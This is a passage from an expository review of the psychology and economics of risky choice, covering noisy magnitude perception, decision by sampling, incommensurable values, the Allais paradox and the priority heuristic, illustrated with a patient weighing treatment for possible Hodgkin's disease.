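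Frydman and Jin found that people's choices between gambles and certain sums were less random when the payoffs came from a narrower range. People also needed a smaller difference between two numerals to judge correctly which was larger when the numerals came from a narrower range. The first model cannot explain this on its own, because a narrower range changes σ but not the noise, ν. Misreading the numerals can't explain it either, since a "7" looks the same whatever other numbers are in the experiment.

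If a noisy sense of number causes risk aversion, people with a more precise sense of number should take more risks. *Predicting Risk Attitudes from the Precision of Mental Magnitude Representation* (Garcia, 2019) set out this test, and Barretto-García and colleagues published the results in 2023. They scanned people's brains during a perceptual task that measured how well they compared quantities, and separately recorded their choices between gambles and certain sums. People whose parietal cortex represented quantities more precisely made less variable choices and were less averse to risk.

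This is better evidence than a good fit to choices, because the researchers measured precision without asking anyone to take a risk. But it is still a correlation, and people who are more attentive or better at arithmetic might have clearer brain signals and also make choices closer to expected value, even if the clearer signals don't cause those choices.

### Value as rank

In all these models, the brain has an internal quantity that represents, at least roughly, an amount of money. In *Decision by Sampling* (2006), Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed that the brain doesn't need one. In their account, people compare an amount with a few others, some from memory and some from the current choice, and notice only which is larger. The amount's subjective value is the fraction of these comparisons in which it is the larger one.

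Suppose Ann remembers gains of $1, $2, $5, $8, $12, $20, $30, $50, $90 and $200, and values a new gain by the fraction of these that it exceeds. A gain of $10 is larger than four of the ten, so its value is 0.4. Gains of $25 and $100 are larger than six and nine of them, so their values are 0.6 and 0.9. To her, $100 is worth only 2.25 times as much as $10. Her values flatten out like the value curve in prospect theory, but only because she remembers more small gains than large ones.

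Stewart and colleagues checked whether people would get such memories from everyday life. Payments into and out of bank accounts included many more small sums than large ones. Small payments out were especially common, so a loss ranks higher among losses than an equal gain does among gains, which would look like loss aversion. They explained the weighting of probabilities similarly: people encounter very low and very high probabilities more often than middling ones, so a small change near 0 or 1 passes more remembered examples than an equal change in the middle.

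Here the samples determine what a payoff or a probability is worth, whereas in the sampling of events people count imagined cases to judge how likely something is. The distance between $10 and $25 in Ann's mind depends on which other amounts she happens to remember, so a week of buying cars could change it. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, that distance reflects the person's preferences.

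Lukasz Walasek and Stewart tested this in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (2015). They asked people to accept or refuse gambles with an even chance of a gain or a loss. For some people, the gains went up to $40 and the losses only to $20, which is a common design in studies of loss aversion. A $15 loss was therefore among the larger losses they saw, while a $15 gain was among the smaller gains, and these people appeared averse to losses. The apparent loss aversion disappeared when gains and losses had the same range, and it reversed when losses had the wider range.

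Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected that the groups had judged different gambles, so their estimates of loss aversion were not comparable. They concluded that the data contained no evidence that loss aversion had disappeared or reversed. Walasek, Stewart and Timothy Mullett replied that the range does affect whether people accept a gamble, but agreed that the usual estimate of loss aversion is unreliable. The objection is strong against the claim in the original paper's title, but weaker against the broader idea that context changes value.

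An effect of range wouldn't show that people use ranks, because efficient coding also predicts that range matters. A sharper test would hold the range constant and change how the sums are distributed within it. If people judge a sum's value by its rank, adding many sums between $10 and $25 should make $10 and $25 seem further apart. Efficient coding could predict something similar if the brain becomes more precise where sums are common, but then people should also choose more consistently between those sums.

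### The same pattern without risk

If the curves come from the difficulty of judging quantities, they should also appear in problems that have the same quantities but no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 held nothing. The lottery paid the contents of one box drawn at random, while what he called the "deterministic mirror" paid the average of all 100 boxes, a certain $22.50. Valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake, whatever a person's attitude to risk.

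In the main experiment, 184 participants valued 12 sets of boxes both as lotteries and as mirrors. On average, they overvalued mirrors with 10 full boxes and undervalued mirrors with 90, and did the reverse when the boxes contained losses. The fourfold pattern was 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and the pattern usually taken for loss aversion was 80 percent as strong. People who departed further from the average in one kind of task tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk consists of mistakes people make when a value is hard to work out.

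Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of participants had made at least one mistake on questions testing whether they understood the payments. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21 percent of Oprea's participants had given incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance of $25. The rate in earlier studies was about 3 percent.

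Confused people can produce the fourfold pattern by accident. Someone who picks values at random between $0 and $25 will value every set of boxes at $12.50 on average, which is too much for a set worth $2.50 and too little for one worth $22.50.

Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the result depends on using medians. Even among participants who made no mistakes on the questions about the rules, the mean value of the mirrors differed from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation with lotteries remained. He had also designed the questions to teach the rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before continuing, and by the last question the error rate for mirrors had fallen by more than half. He argued that excluding everyone who made even one mistake therefore counts confusion that the training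 had already removed.

He is right that one early mistake is poor evidence of lasting confusion, but his other evidence is weaker than it looks. A few careless people can move a mean without moving a median, and someone who is careless about mirrors will probably be careless about lotteries, which would produce the correlation. The fact that about three quarters of the errors were in the predicted direction adds little support, because nine tenths of the values between $0 and $25 lie above $2.50, so random answers to that question would mostly err the same way.

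Simple choices between two options avoid part of this problem, because random answers will split evenly instead of looking like prospect theory. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made almost the same choices between lotteries as between mirrors. But according to Data Colada, George Wu found large differences. His participants were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, as prospect theory predicts, but showed no such difference with mirrors.

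The largest study so far supports the critics. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports 74,000 decisions from more than 4,000 people. The researchers studied caution over small stakes and one of Allais's patterns, in which dividing both options' chances of winning by the same number changes which one people prefer. Both patterns also appeared in riskless versions of the tasks. But when the researchers emphasized that there was no risk, or counted only the tasks people had understood, the patterns became much weaker in the riskless tasks and stayed strong in the risky ones.

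This is a problem for the noise model as well as for Oprea. A guaranteed 58 percent of $20 involves the same sums as a 58 percent chance of $20, so a noisy sense of money should cause the same apparent caution in both. Khaw and colleagues could reply that people treat the riskless version as arithmetic and work it out exactly, but don't treat a gamble that way. That is plausible, since only the riskless version has a correct answer that everyone would accept. If so, a riskless task can't show how much noise affects choices in a risky one.

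### How sure people are of their own choices

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber measure cognitive uncertainty, which they define as a person's uncertainty about which decision is best for them, given their own preferences. This differs from uncertainty about what will happen, since someone can be certain that they want to bet on a coin toss without knowing how the coin will land. After each choice, participants state the percentage chance that it was their best decision.

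People who report more cognitive uncertainty respond less to changes in the problem. Suppose someone isn't sure what a chance of winning $100 is worth to them, so they start from its expected value and move their answer a fifth of the way towards $50. They will give $18 for a 10 percent chance and $82 for a 90 percent chance, a mild form of the fourfold pattern for gains. Doubt also pulls the estimates people make from a few remembered cases towards the middle.

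Bernheim and colleagues question what people mean when they say they are unsure of a decision. When asked why they had been unsure, people most often said that they could not know what they would receive, which seems to express doubt about the outcome rather than the decision. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question to separate the two. In 74 percent of the cases where this reason ranked highest, people said that not knowing the outcome had made it hard to decide what was best. Existing data on 948 choices between a gamble and a certain sum also suggest that uncertain outcomes make decisions harder, since people contradicted themselves more often when the gamble's outcomes were more spread out.

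Bernheim and colleagues also found that people who were cautious over small stakes tended to report less uncertainty than people who were not. If reported uncertainty measured the noise in someone's sense of money, Khaw and colleagues' model would predict the opposite. People may not know how noisy their perception is. Enke and Graeber point out that confident people are often wrong, and they don't propose cognitive uncertainty as a general test for mistakes. They suggest that an anomalous choice may be a reasonable response to imperfect information about one's own best option, rather than a mistake or an unusual taste. A patient who wants treatment at a 2 percent chance of Hodgkin's disease might be in that position. By asking how sure she is, her doctor could learn whether she wants help with the decision, but not whether the decision is wrong.

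## Whether all values fit on one scale

A patient may hesitate between treating and waiting because the possible outcomes differ in kind. Waiting risks an early death, while treatment risks months of needless pain and expense. To use the expected-utility formula, she must put every kind of value on a single scale, where she can compare them and trade one against another. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, find this assumption in most models of choice in economics and psychology. Even prospect theory, which treats gains and losses differently, puts both on one scale of value.

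### The price of a small risk of death

Pathfinder's builders needed a scale that covered harms from an unnecessary course of antibiotics to a missed case of Hodgkin's disease. Heckerman and colleagues explain that decisions sometimes involve weighing a large chance of a small harm against a small chance of a large one. For example, a patient with a 0.001 chance of syphilis may still want antibiotics.

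One way to build such a scale is to ask people how much money they would want for taking a risk, and to assume that this price is proportional to the risk. Suppose a man would accept a one in ten thousand chance of death for $1,000. On that assumption, his life is worth $10 million to him (10,000 × $1,000), and he would let somebody kill him for that amount.

Ronald Howard, who helped to found the field of decision analysis, avoided this paradox in a paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined paying a person to take a black pill that kills instantly and painlessly with probability p. In his model, immediate death has a utility of −1. Longer and richer lives have utilities closer to 0, but no life reaches it. Howard's example is a 25-year-old man who can spend $20,000 a year beyond bare survival, and whose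 present prospects have an expected utility of −0.103. However much money he received, taking the pill could never be worth more than

p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 0 = −p

so no payment would persuade him if p were above 0.103. He would refuse to play Russian roulette, where p is 1/6, at any price. For small risks, though, his price is almost exactly proportional to the risk. He wants about $2.43 for each one-in-a-million chance of death, a unit that Howard named the micromort, and therefore $243 for a risk of one in ten thousand.

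The same man could pay at most $363,000 to escape certain death, because he can give up only what he would otherwise have spent. He can consistently refuse any amount of money in exchange for his life, even though he can pay only a limited amount to save it.

Heckerman and colleagues asked Nathwani what he would pay to avoid chances of death between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. His answers were proportional to the risk to within a factor of 2, and Pathfinder used their median rate, $20 per micromort. He would pay $100 to avoid taking antibiotics, so at that rate taking them is as bad for him as a risk of 5 micromorts. Assuming that they cure syphilis, he should take them against a 0.001 chance of the disease if leaving it untreated would be worse for him than a risk of 5 / 0.001 = 5,000 micromorts.

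Howard's method lets anyone willing to answer such questions construct a common scale. It is harder to tell whether Nathwani already had one in his head or made it up as he answered.

### Strict priority

Some people would reject any exchange rate between life and money. Suppose a woman ranks treatments by her chance of survival and considers the cost only if two treatments offer exactly the same chance. Her preferences are complete and transitive. Yet the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function can represent preferences like these if the first good, here the chance of survival, can vary continuously.

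Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives a short proof. Applied to her, it starts by assuming that a utility function u exists, and considers a cheap and an expensive treatment at every possible chance of survival.

1. At any chance a, she prefers the cheap treatment, so u(a, cheap) is greater than u(a, expensive). The two utilities mark the ends of an interval of numbers.
2. If b is a higher chance than a, she prefers even the expensive treatment at b to the cheap one at a. The interval for b therefore lies entirely above the interval for a.
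3. Every interval contains a fraction, meaning one whole number divided by another. Since the intervals never overlap, each chance of survival has a fraction of its own.
4. Mathematicians can put all the fractions in a numbered list, but no such list can include all the real numbers between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions to go round, so u cannot exist.

The problem disappears if the first good comes in whole units. Somebody who puts saving lives before gaining money can use the utility n + m/(1 + m), where n is the number of lives and m is the money in dollars. The second term never reaches 1, so no amount of money outweighs a life. But this works only when the outcomes are certain. A sure dollar adds 0.5 to expected utility, while a 1 percent chance of saving a life adds only 0.01, so the calculation favours the dollar.

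A computer can easily follow a strict priority by storing two numbers for each option and comparing the second only when the first is tied. Debreu's result rules out combining the two into one number that preserves the ranking. Probably few people have such priorities, though. Someone who put survival strictly above money would have to spend all her savings on a treatment that improved her chance of survival by one in a billion.

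### A lawyer, a philosopher and $1,000

Strict priority at least gives a ranking. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, discusses choices in which there may be none, such as that between a career in corporate law and one in philosophy. The "small-improvement argument" goes as follows:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the same career without it.
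3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. The two original careers are therefore not equally good, since any improvement to one of two equally good options would make it the better one.

If the premises are true, neither career is better than the other, and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the idea to a hint in Savage's 1954 book and to a version about preferences that R. Duncan Luce published in 1958.

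One reply is that one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, but nobody can tell which. This is plausible for careers, because it is hard to know how either life would turn out. Chang answers with a simpler case, in which someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds neither tastier. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea tastes better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She seems to know everything relevant to which drink tastes better to her, so it is hard to say what fact she could be missing.

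Chang also argues that a committee can study two philosophers' work so thoroughly that it has positive evidence that neither is more talented. This argument is less convincing, because the committee would probably get the same impression if one were very slightly more talented.

Another reply is that "better than" is vague, like "bald". Just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, there may be no fact about which career is better. Premise 1 would then be neither true nor false.

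Chang accepts the argument's conclusion but thinks the careers are still comparable. In her view they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, and imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She argues that such a small step could not make two artists incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning, adding one hair at a time, would prove that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Chang thinks her cases are different from borderline ones, but her argument relies on the same assumption as the baldness argument, that a small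 step cannot change whether the term applies.

The disagreement matters to the patient. If she is merely unsure which option is better, she might find out by learning more about the treatment, but more information won't help her rank options that are on a par. In that case, she could reasonably choose either.

### People who cannot decide

Most choice experiments can't detect incomplete preferences, because participants have to pick something. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) estimated people's preferences from their answers and paid them according to the estimates instead of the choices themselves. Of the participants, 39 percent expressed incomplete preferences between gambles. The figure was about the same when people knew the chances, which suggests that imprecise tastes were the main cause. When people had to choose anyway, they reversed their preferences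 more often.

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports an experiment in which some participants could put off choosing. Most of those who did so departed from utility maximization mainly by hesitating, rather than by making choices that contradicted one another. Transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than a complete ranking did. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half the participants chose as if they ranked one option above another only when it was better at every probability they took seriously. Simple mistakes could not explain this pattern.

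Some apparent indecision may be indifference. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), people could select several items from a menu, but lost money if they later wanted an item they had left out. Most of the 138 participants came close to maximizing utility once they could express indifference this way. By the small-improvement argument, offering an extra dollar may distinguish indifference from an inability to compare the options, because an indifferent person will switch for the dollar, while someone who can't compare them may not.

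### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people understand a trade but refuse to make it. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca, who in 1997 named the values behind such refusals "protected values", asked people about acts such as destroying natural forests. People could answer that an act was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. Those who did also tended to think that the amount of damage made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with a scale on which more damage is worse.

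Philip Tetlock and colleagues found in 2000 that people may disapprove of someone for even considering a trade. Their participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even when he then saved the boy. If he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for taking his time.

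People often make exceptions to these refusals. Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that people who had called a value absolute accepted trade-offs after thinking of counterexamples, or when the harm was small and unlikely and the benefit was large. A defender of the common scale can say that these people had given the value a very high but finite weight, and called it infinite because nobody had yet offered them enough in exchange. This explanation fits Baron and Leshner's results better than it fits the administrator's case. The hospital's other needs presumably included saving patients, so on a common scale he was weighing lives against lives in both versions. People seem to have objected to exchanging a life for money, whatever the money would have bought.

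People may not value lives consistently. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, observes that people vigorously protect a single life when it is the only one at risk, but value it much less when it is one of many. Prospect theory's value curve has this effect. If lives followed the curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for monetary gains, saving the 1,001st person would be worth about 38 percent as much as saving the first.

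### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A common scale should give the same ranking however an experimenter asks about it. Consider these two bets:

| | Win | Lose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35/36 chance of $4 | 1/36 chance of $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 chance of $16 | 25/36 chance of $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people who are offered a safe bet, with a high chance of a small win, or a long shot, with a lower chance of a larger win, choose the safe bet but ask for more money to sell the long shot. In an experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

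Fioretti (2009), in *Either, Or. Exploration of an Emerging Decision Theory*, cites evidence that people focus on the probability of winning when they choose between gambles, and on the size of the prize when they price them. He concludes that preferences are neither stable nor coherent, so there is no utility function for choices or prices to reveal. On this view, people construct a value when asked for one, and the question affects that value.

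Defenders of stable preferences attribute inconsistent choices to error. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), a smaller proportion of people broke each of six principles, including transitivity and independence, in the last round than in the first. People's inconsistencies can also be fairly small. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) studied how 154 people divided money among three investments. Only 20 made choices that some well-behaved utility function could reproduce exactly, and nobody's choices fitted expected utility exactly. But for most of the other 134, the researchers could remove the contradictions by shrinking each budget by less than a fifth.

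Random error can't explain the 1971 result, though. People who really preferred the safe bet, and made occasional mistakes in pricing, would still price it higher more often than not, so the error would have to be systematic. Perhaps people who price the long shot start from $16 and don't come down far enough, in which case only their choices reveal their real preferences. This defence is reasonable, but it needs an independent reason to trust choices over prices.

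A third explanation is that people's preferences are incomplete. *Constructive Decision Theory* cites an argument by Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok that reversals are compatible with rational choice if people cannot compare the bets. Choosing and pricing may then lead them to favor different bets. Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that forced choices produce more reversals fits this account.

Reversals also raise a doubt about Pathfinder's scale. Its builders measured minor harms by asking Nathwani for prices, and major ones by asking at what risk of death he would take the magic pill. If the two kinds of question draw on different values, he may not consider antibiotics rated at 5 micromorts equivalent to a 5 in a million chance of death from the pill.

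### Can selectors weigh research against teaching?

Walasek and Brown think that people have no universal scale even for everyday choices. They imagine a university comparing two job candidates by their teaching ratings, out of 10, and their h-indexes, which measure how often other researchers cite their work. One candidate has an h-index of 62 and a teaching rating of 4, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7. Walasek and Brown argue that no higher value, such as "academic quality", lets the selectors weigh a 22-point difference in h-index against a 3-point difference in teaching rating. If the selectors consider only these two candidates, they have to decide by research alone or teaching alone.

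If people can only rank options on each value, combining the rankings can fail to identify a best option. Suppose three candidates are ranked A, B, C on research, B, C, A on teaching, and C, A, B on service to the department. A beats B on two of the three values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so there is no best candidate. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can avoid every problem of this sort while meeting a few mild conditions. Walasek and Brown see this as a source of the inconsistencies in people's choices.

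Their conclusion seems too strong, however. If one candidate had an h-index of 62 and a teaching rating of 2, and the other had 61 and 9, most selectors would choose the second without deciding that research doesn't matter. To do this, they need at least a rough idea of how much teaching one h-index point is worth.

### Value signals in the brain

Recordings from monkeys' brains provide some evidence for a common scale. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is equally willing to take one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, it values them equally. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, responded to the value of the chosen juice regardless of which juice it was, so they would fire about as strongly for one drop of A as for three of B. Padoa-Schioppa's group later showed that electrically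 stimulating this area could bias monkeys' choices, so its activity probably affects what they choose.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that brains may not compute economic values at all. An animal can learn directly which action to take in a situation, or compare options one feature at a time, without giving each option a total value. Brain signals that rise with value may reflect something else that rises with it, such as attention. Changing a monkey's choices by stimulating its brain doesn't rule this out, because the stimulation could work by disturbing the monkey's attention.

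The neurons are good evidence that a monkey's brain can register the worth of different juices in similar terms. But both juices are rewarding drinks, and Walasek and Brown accept that people can make trade-offs when two features serve the same value. A universal scale would have to cover very different goods. In 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues found that activity in one region of the human brain rose with the value of snacks, trinkets and monetary gambles. This is better evidence for such a scale, but a brain scan averages over many neurons, so it can't show that the same ones respond to all three goods. The finding also provides little evidence about how people weigh pain against a risk of death.

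### Several utility functions at once

A theorist can represent rough exchange rates by assigning a person a set of utility functions instead of one. The person prefers A to B only if A has the higher expected utility under every function in the set. If A has the higher expected utility under some functions and B under others, the person has no preference between them.

Suppose the patient can't say exactly how bad needless treatment would be, and any utility from 0.93 to 0.97 seems reasonable to her. With a 0.1 chance of Hodgkin's disease, treating has an expected utility between 0.927 and 0.963, and waiting has an expected utility of 0.940. Some utilities in her range favour treating and others favour waiting, so she has no preference between the two. She should still treat if the chance of disease is above about 12 percent and wait if it is below about 6 percent, because every utility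 in her range then favours the same option.

The set also reproduces the small-improvement argument. A slightly gentler treatment might add 0.001 to the utility of needless treatment under every function, which would make it worth between 0.928 and 0.964. She would prefer it to the original treatment because it is worth more under every function, but she would still have no preference between it and waiting. Ranges alone are not enough to establish that she prefers the gentler treatment, because those for the two treatments overlap almost entirely, so the treatments have to be compared function by function.

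It is less clear whether a set of functions can represent parity. *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that intervals of value can't represent it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Wlodek Rabinowicz that two options are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either. We could then read each function in the set as one reasonable way to weigh the values.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) identifies a problem with using sets of functions. They can violate the seemingly obvious principle that anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one of its possible prizes to a possible prize of the other. Suppose a person has two functions, one that counts only apples and one that counts only oranges. A coin toss between four apples and four oranges gives two of each fruit on average, so it beats a guaranteed basket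 of one apple and one orange under both functions, and the person prefers it. Yet the person prefers neither four apples nor four oranges to the basket, because the basket has more of the other fruit. The paper proves that no theory can keep both this principle and the independence axiom if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options.

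## Whether people multiply and add when they choose

People can also break the independence axiom when they have no trouble making up their minds. Maurice Allais showed this in 1953 with two pairs of gambles, which Johnson and Busemeyer (2010), in *Decision making under risk and uncertainty*, give with these prizes:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing
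- C: an 11 percent chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10 percent chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Most people choose A over B, and D over C. To see the conflict, imagine that somebody will draw one of 100 numbered tickets:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $0 | $5 million |
| C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
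| D | $0 | $0 | $5 million |

Within each pair, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option you take, so under the independence axiom they should not affect the choice. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

No choice of utilities is consistent with both preferences. Let the utility of nothing be 0, of $1 million be 1, and of $5 million be v. Preferring A to B implies 1 > 0.89 + 0.10v, so v is less than 1.1. But preferring D to C implies 0.10v > 0.11, so v is more than 1.1.

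Allais thought the choices could be reasonable, since winning nothing is more painful for someone who has turned down a certain million. People may like A because it is certain, or because it can't leave them with nothing. Elif Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues (2021) separated these motives with a third pair of options, in which tickets 1 to 89 paid $8 million under both. Neither option was now certain, but one could still pay nothing. The wish to avoid a chance of nothing explained people's choices better than a taste for certainty did.

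Prospect theory fits Allais's choices by changing the weights. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve, raising a chance from 99 to 100 percent adds 8.8 points of weight, while raising it from 10 to 11 percent adds only 0.9. Someone who followed the theory exactly would still multiply and add. To find out whether people do this, researchers have to study what people do between seeing the gambles and choosing one.

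### What people look at

A person who multiplies and adds should look from a prize to its probability, then to the next prize in the same gamble, and turn to the other gamble only after finishing the first. They also need every number equally. Somebody who compares the gambles one feature at a time should look back and forth between them. Researchers can record where people look with an eye tracker, or with an information board, which hides each number behind a box until the person clicks on the box.

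Fiedler and Glöckner (2012), in *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice*, tracked the eyes of 21 people in one study and 36 in another as they made 50 choices between pairs of gambles. On average, they moved their gaze about 14 times within a gamble and five or six times between gambles per decision. This pattern is more consistent with weighting and adding than with comparing the gambles one feature at a time.

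Other results suggest that people weren't doing the sum. Fixations tend to last half a second or more when people calculate deliberately, but only 2 or 3 percent of theirs did. People looked more often at prizes that were large or likely, although the sum requires all of them. They also took longer when the gambles had similar expected values, but working out two totals takes the same amount of arithmetic whether or not the totals are close.

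An information board gave a different picture. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, had 40 students choose between 24 pairs of gambles with similar expected values:

| Move from one box to the next | Weighting and adding predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| From a prize to its probability, or back | 57% | 35–38% |
| Any other move within a gamble | 29% | 17–19% |
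| To the same feature of the other gamble | 14% | 23–26% |

The remaining moves were to a different feature of the other gamble. Weighting and adding predicted the order of search no better than assuming people clicked at random. Clicking takes more effort than moving one's eyes, so the board may have changed how people searched.

Pachur and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which Su and colleagues compared how people search when they are weighting and adding with how they search when they choose freely. People who were weighting and adding looked at all the numbers about equally often, but people who chose freely searched quite differently. The results suggest that most people don't work out expected values step by step, though they could still be combining chances and prizes in a quicker and rougher way.

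### The priority heuristic

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic* (2006), proposed that people don't combine them at all. For two gambles with no losses and two possible prizes each, their rule is:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower one.
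3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

People supposedly round the tenth in step 1 to a convenient number, such as 1, 2, 5 or 10.

A person who follows the rule reproduces Allais's pattern without multiplying or adding. In the first pair, the largest gain is $5 million, and a tenth of that is $500,000. The minimum gains, $1 million for A and nothing for B, differ by more than this, so the person takes A and ignores the probabilities. In the second pair, both minimum gains are zero. The chances of getting nothing, 89 and 90 percent, differ too little to count, so the person takes D for its $5 million.

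If the patient who may have Hodgkin's disease applied the rule to her utilities, she would compare the worst outcome of treatment, 0.90, with the worst outcome of waiting, 0.40. The difference is more than a tenth of the best outcome, 1.00, so she would choose treatment. She would do the same if the chance of Hodgkin's were one in a thousand, because she would decide before considering the probabilities. Brandstätter and colleagues tested the rule on gambles for money and didn't propose it for cases like hers, but the example shows how much the procedure used to choose can matter to someone giving advice.

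They tested the rule on 260 problems from four earlier studies. It predicted the majority's choice in 87 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for the 1992 version of prospect theory and 69 to 79 percent for two other theories that weight and add. The rule had no adjustable numbers, while the other theories used numbers estimated from other people's choices in other problems. When the researchers fitted prospect theory's numbers to the same choices it was predicting, it got 87 to 99 percent right in three of the four sets.

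Some evidence about process also favoured the rule. In an experiment with 121 students, choices that require all three of the rule's steps took slightly longer than choices that require only one. For gambles with two prizes, the median times were 10.1 and 9.3 seconds. The rule also predicted the order of search better than weighting and adding did in the information-board study, three of whose four authors had devised the rule. But the students in that study did not look at the minimum gains more often than the maximum gains when, according to the rule, the minimums alone should have decided the choice. Eric Johnson and colleagues had earlier run 28 tests of the rule's predictions about search. Eleven results matched the predictions, three went the opposite way, and the rest showed no reliable difference.

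The high score on majority choices has a simple weakness, which is that the gamble the rule picks is often better in other ways too. Hilbig (2008), in *One-reason decision making in risky choice?*, therefore looked for pairs like this one:

| | Higher gain | Lower gain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 40% chance of 4,000 | 60% chance of 1,200 | 2,320 |
| Second gamble | 50% chance of 3,150 | 50% chance of 950 | 2,050 |

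The rule picks the second gamble, because the minimums are close and its chance of the minimum is 10 points lower. The first gamble has the higher minimum, the higher maximum and the higher average. (The paper gives its average as 2,640, which seems to be a slip.)

Hilbig gave 41 people 36 pairs of gambles in which none, one, two or three of the other features agreed with the rule. If people ignore those features, the number that agree should make no difference. But people chose as the rule predicts 96 percent of the time when two or three agreed, 39 percent when one did, and 19 percent when none did. They were also slowest, at 9.9 seconds, when the features split evenly between the two gambles. Each person might use a similar rule but consider the features in a different order, so Hilbig tried every order and found the best one for each person. The share of choices that fitted still fell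 from 96 percent to 27 percent.

*Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making* (Birnbaum, 2010) tested all rules of this kind at once, whatever their order and thresholds. One of its gambles offered an even chance of $40 or $30, and another offered an even chance of $100 or nothing. Some people take the first for its guaranteed $30. If the chance of the higher prize rises to 95 percent in both, people who compare one feature at a time have no reason to switch, because the chances are still equal across the two gambles. People who combine chances with prizes may well switch to the second, since the extra $60 is now almost certain.

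In Birnbaum's experiments, most people's choices showed this kind of interaction between chances and prizes. For most people, two small advantages together also changed a choice that neither changed alone. Few people's choices fitted any rule that compares one feature at a time.

The priority heuristic also implies that some preferences are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Amos Tversky had found such a circle in 1969, using five gambles that ranged from a 29 percent chance of $5.00 to a 46 percent chance of $4.00. The chances of neighbouring gambles differed by only 4 or 5 percentage points, and people usually chose the larger prize. The chances of the two extreme gambles differed by 17 points, and people chose the smaller, likelier prize 63 percent of the time. Birnbaum looked for the circle that the heuristic predicts and found it in very few people.

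The heuristic therefore fails as a general account of risky choice, though people may sometimes use rules like it. Brandstätter and colleagues acknowledged that it does badly when one gamble's expected value is more than about twice the other's. For example, it favours an 86 percent chance of 19 over a 74 percent chance of 88, but most people don't. In a second experiment, Pachur and colleagues found that people seemed to rely on it more in difficult choices and to make more trade-offs in easy ones. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) also reports that people adapt their strategy to the problem and generally make good use of limited effort, although they tend to collect too little information.

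### Adding up evidence

A person could also combine chances and prizes without doing any multiplication. In decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, people imagine one possible outcome at a time, and imagine likely outcomes more often than unlikely ones. Each time, they register how much better one option would be than the other, and add this to a running total. They choose when the total reaches a threshold. In a simplified form, the patient's total E changes like this:

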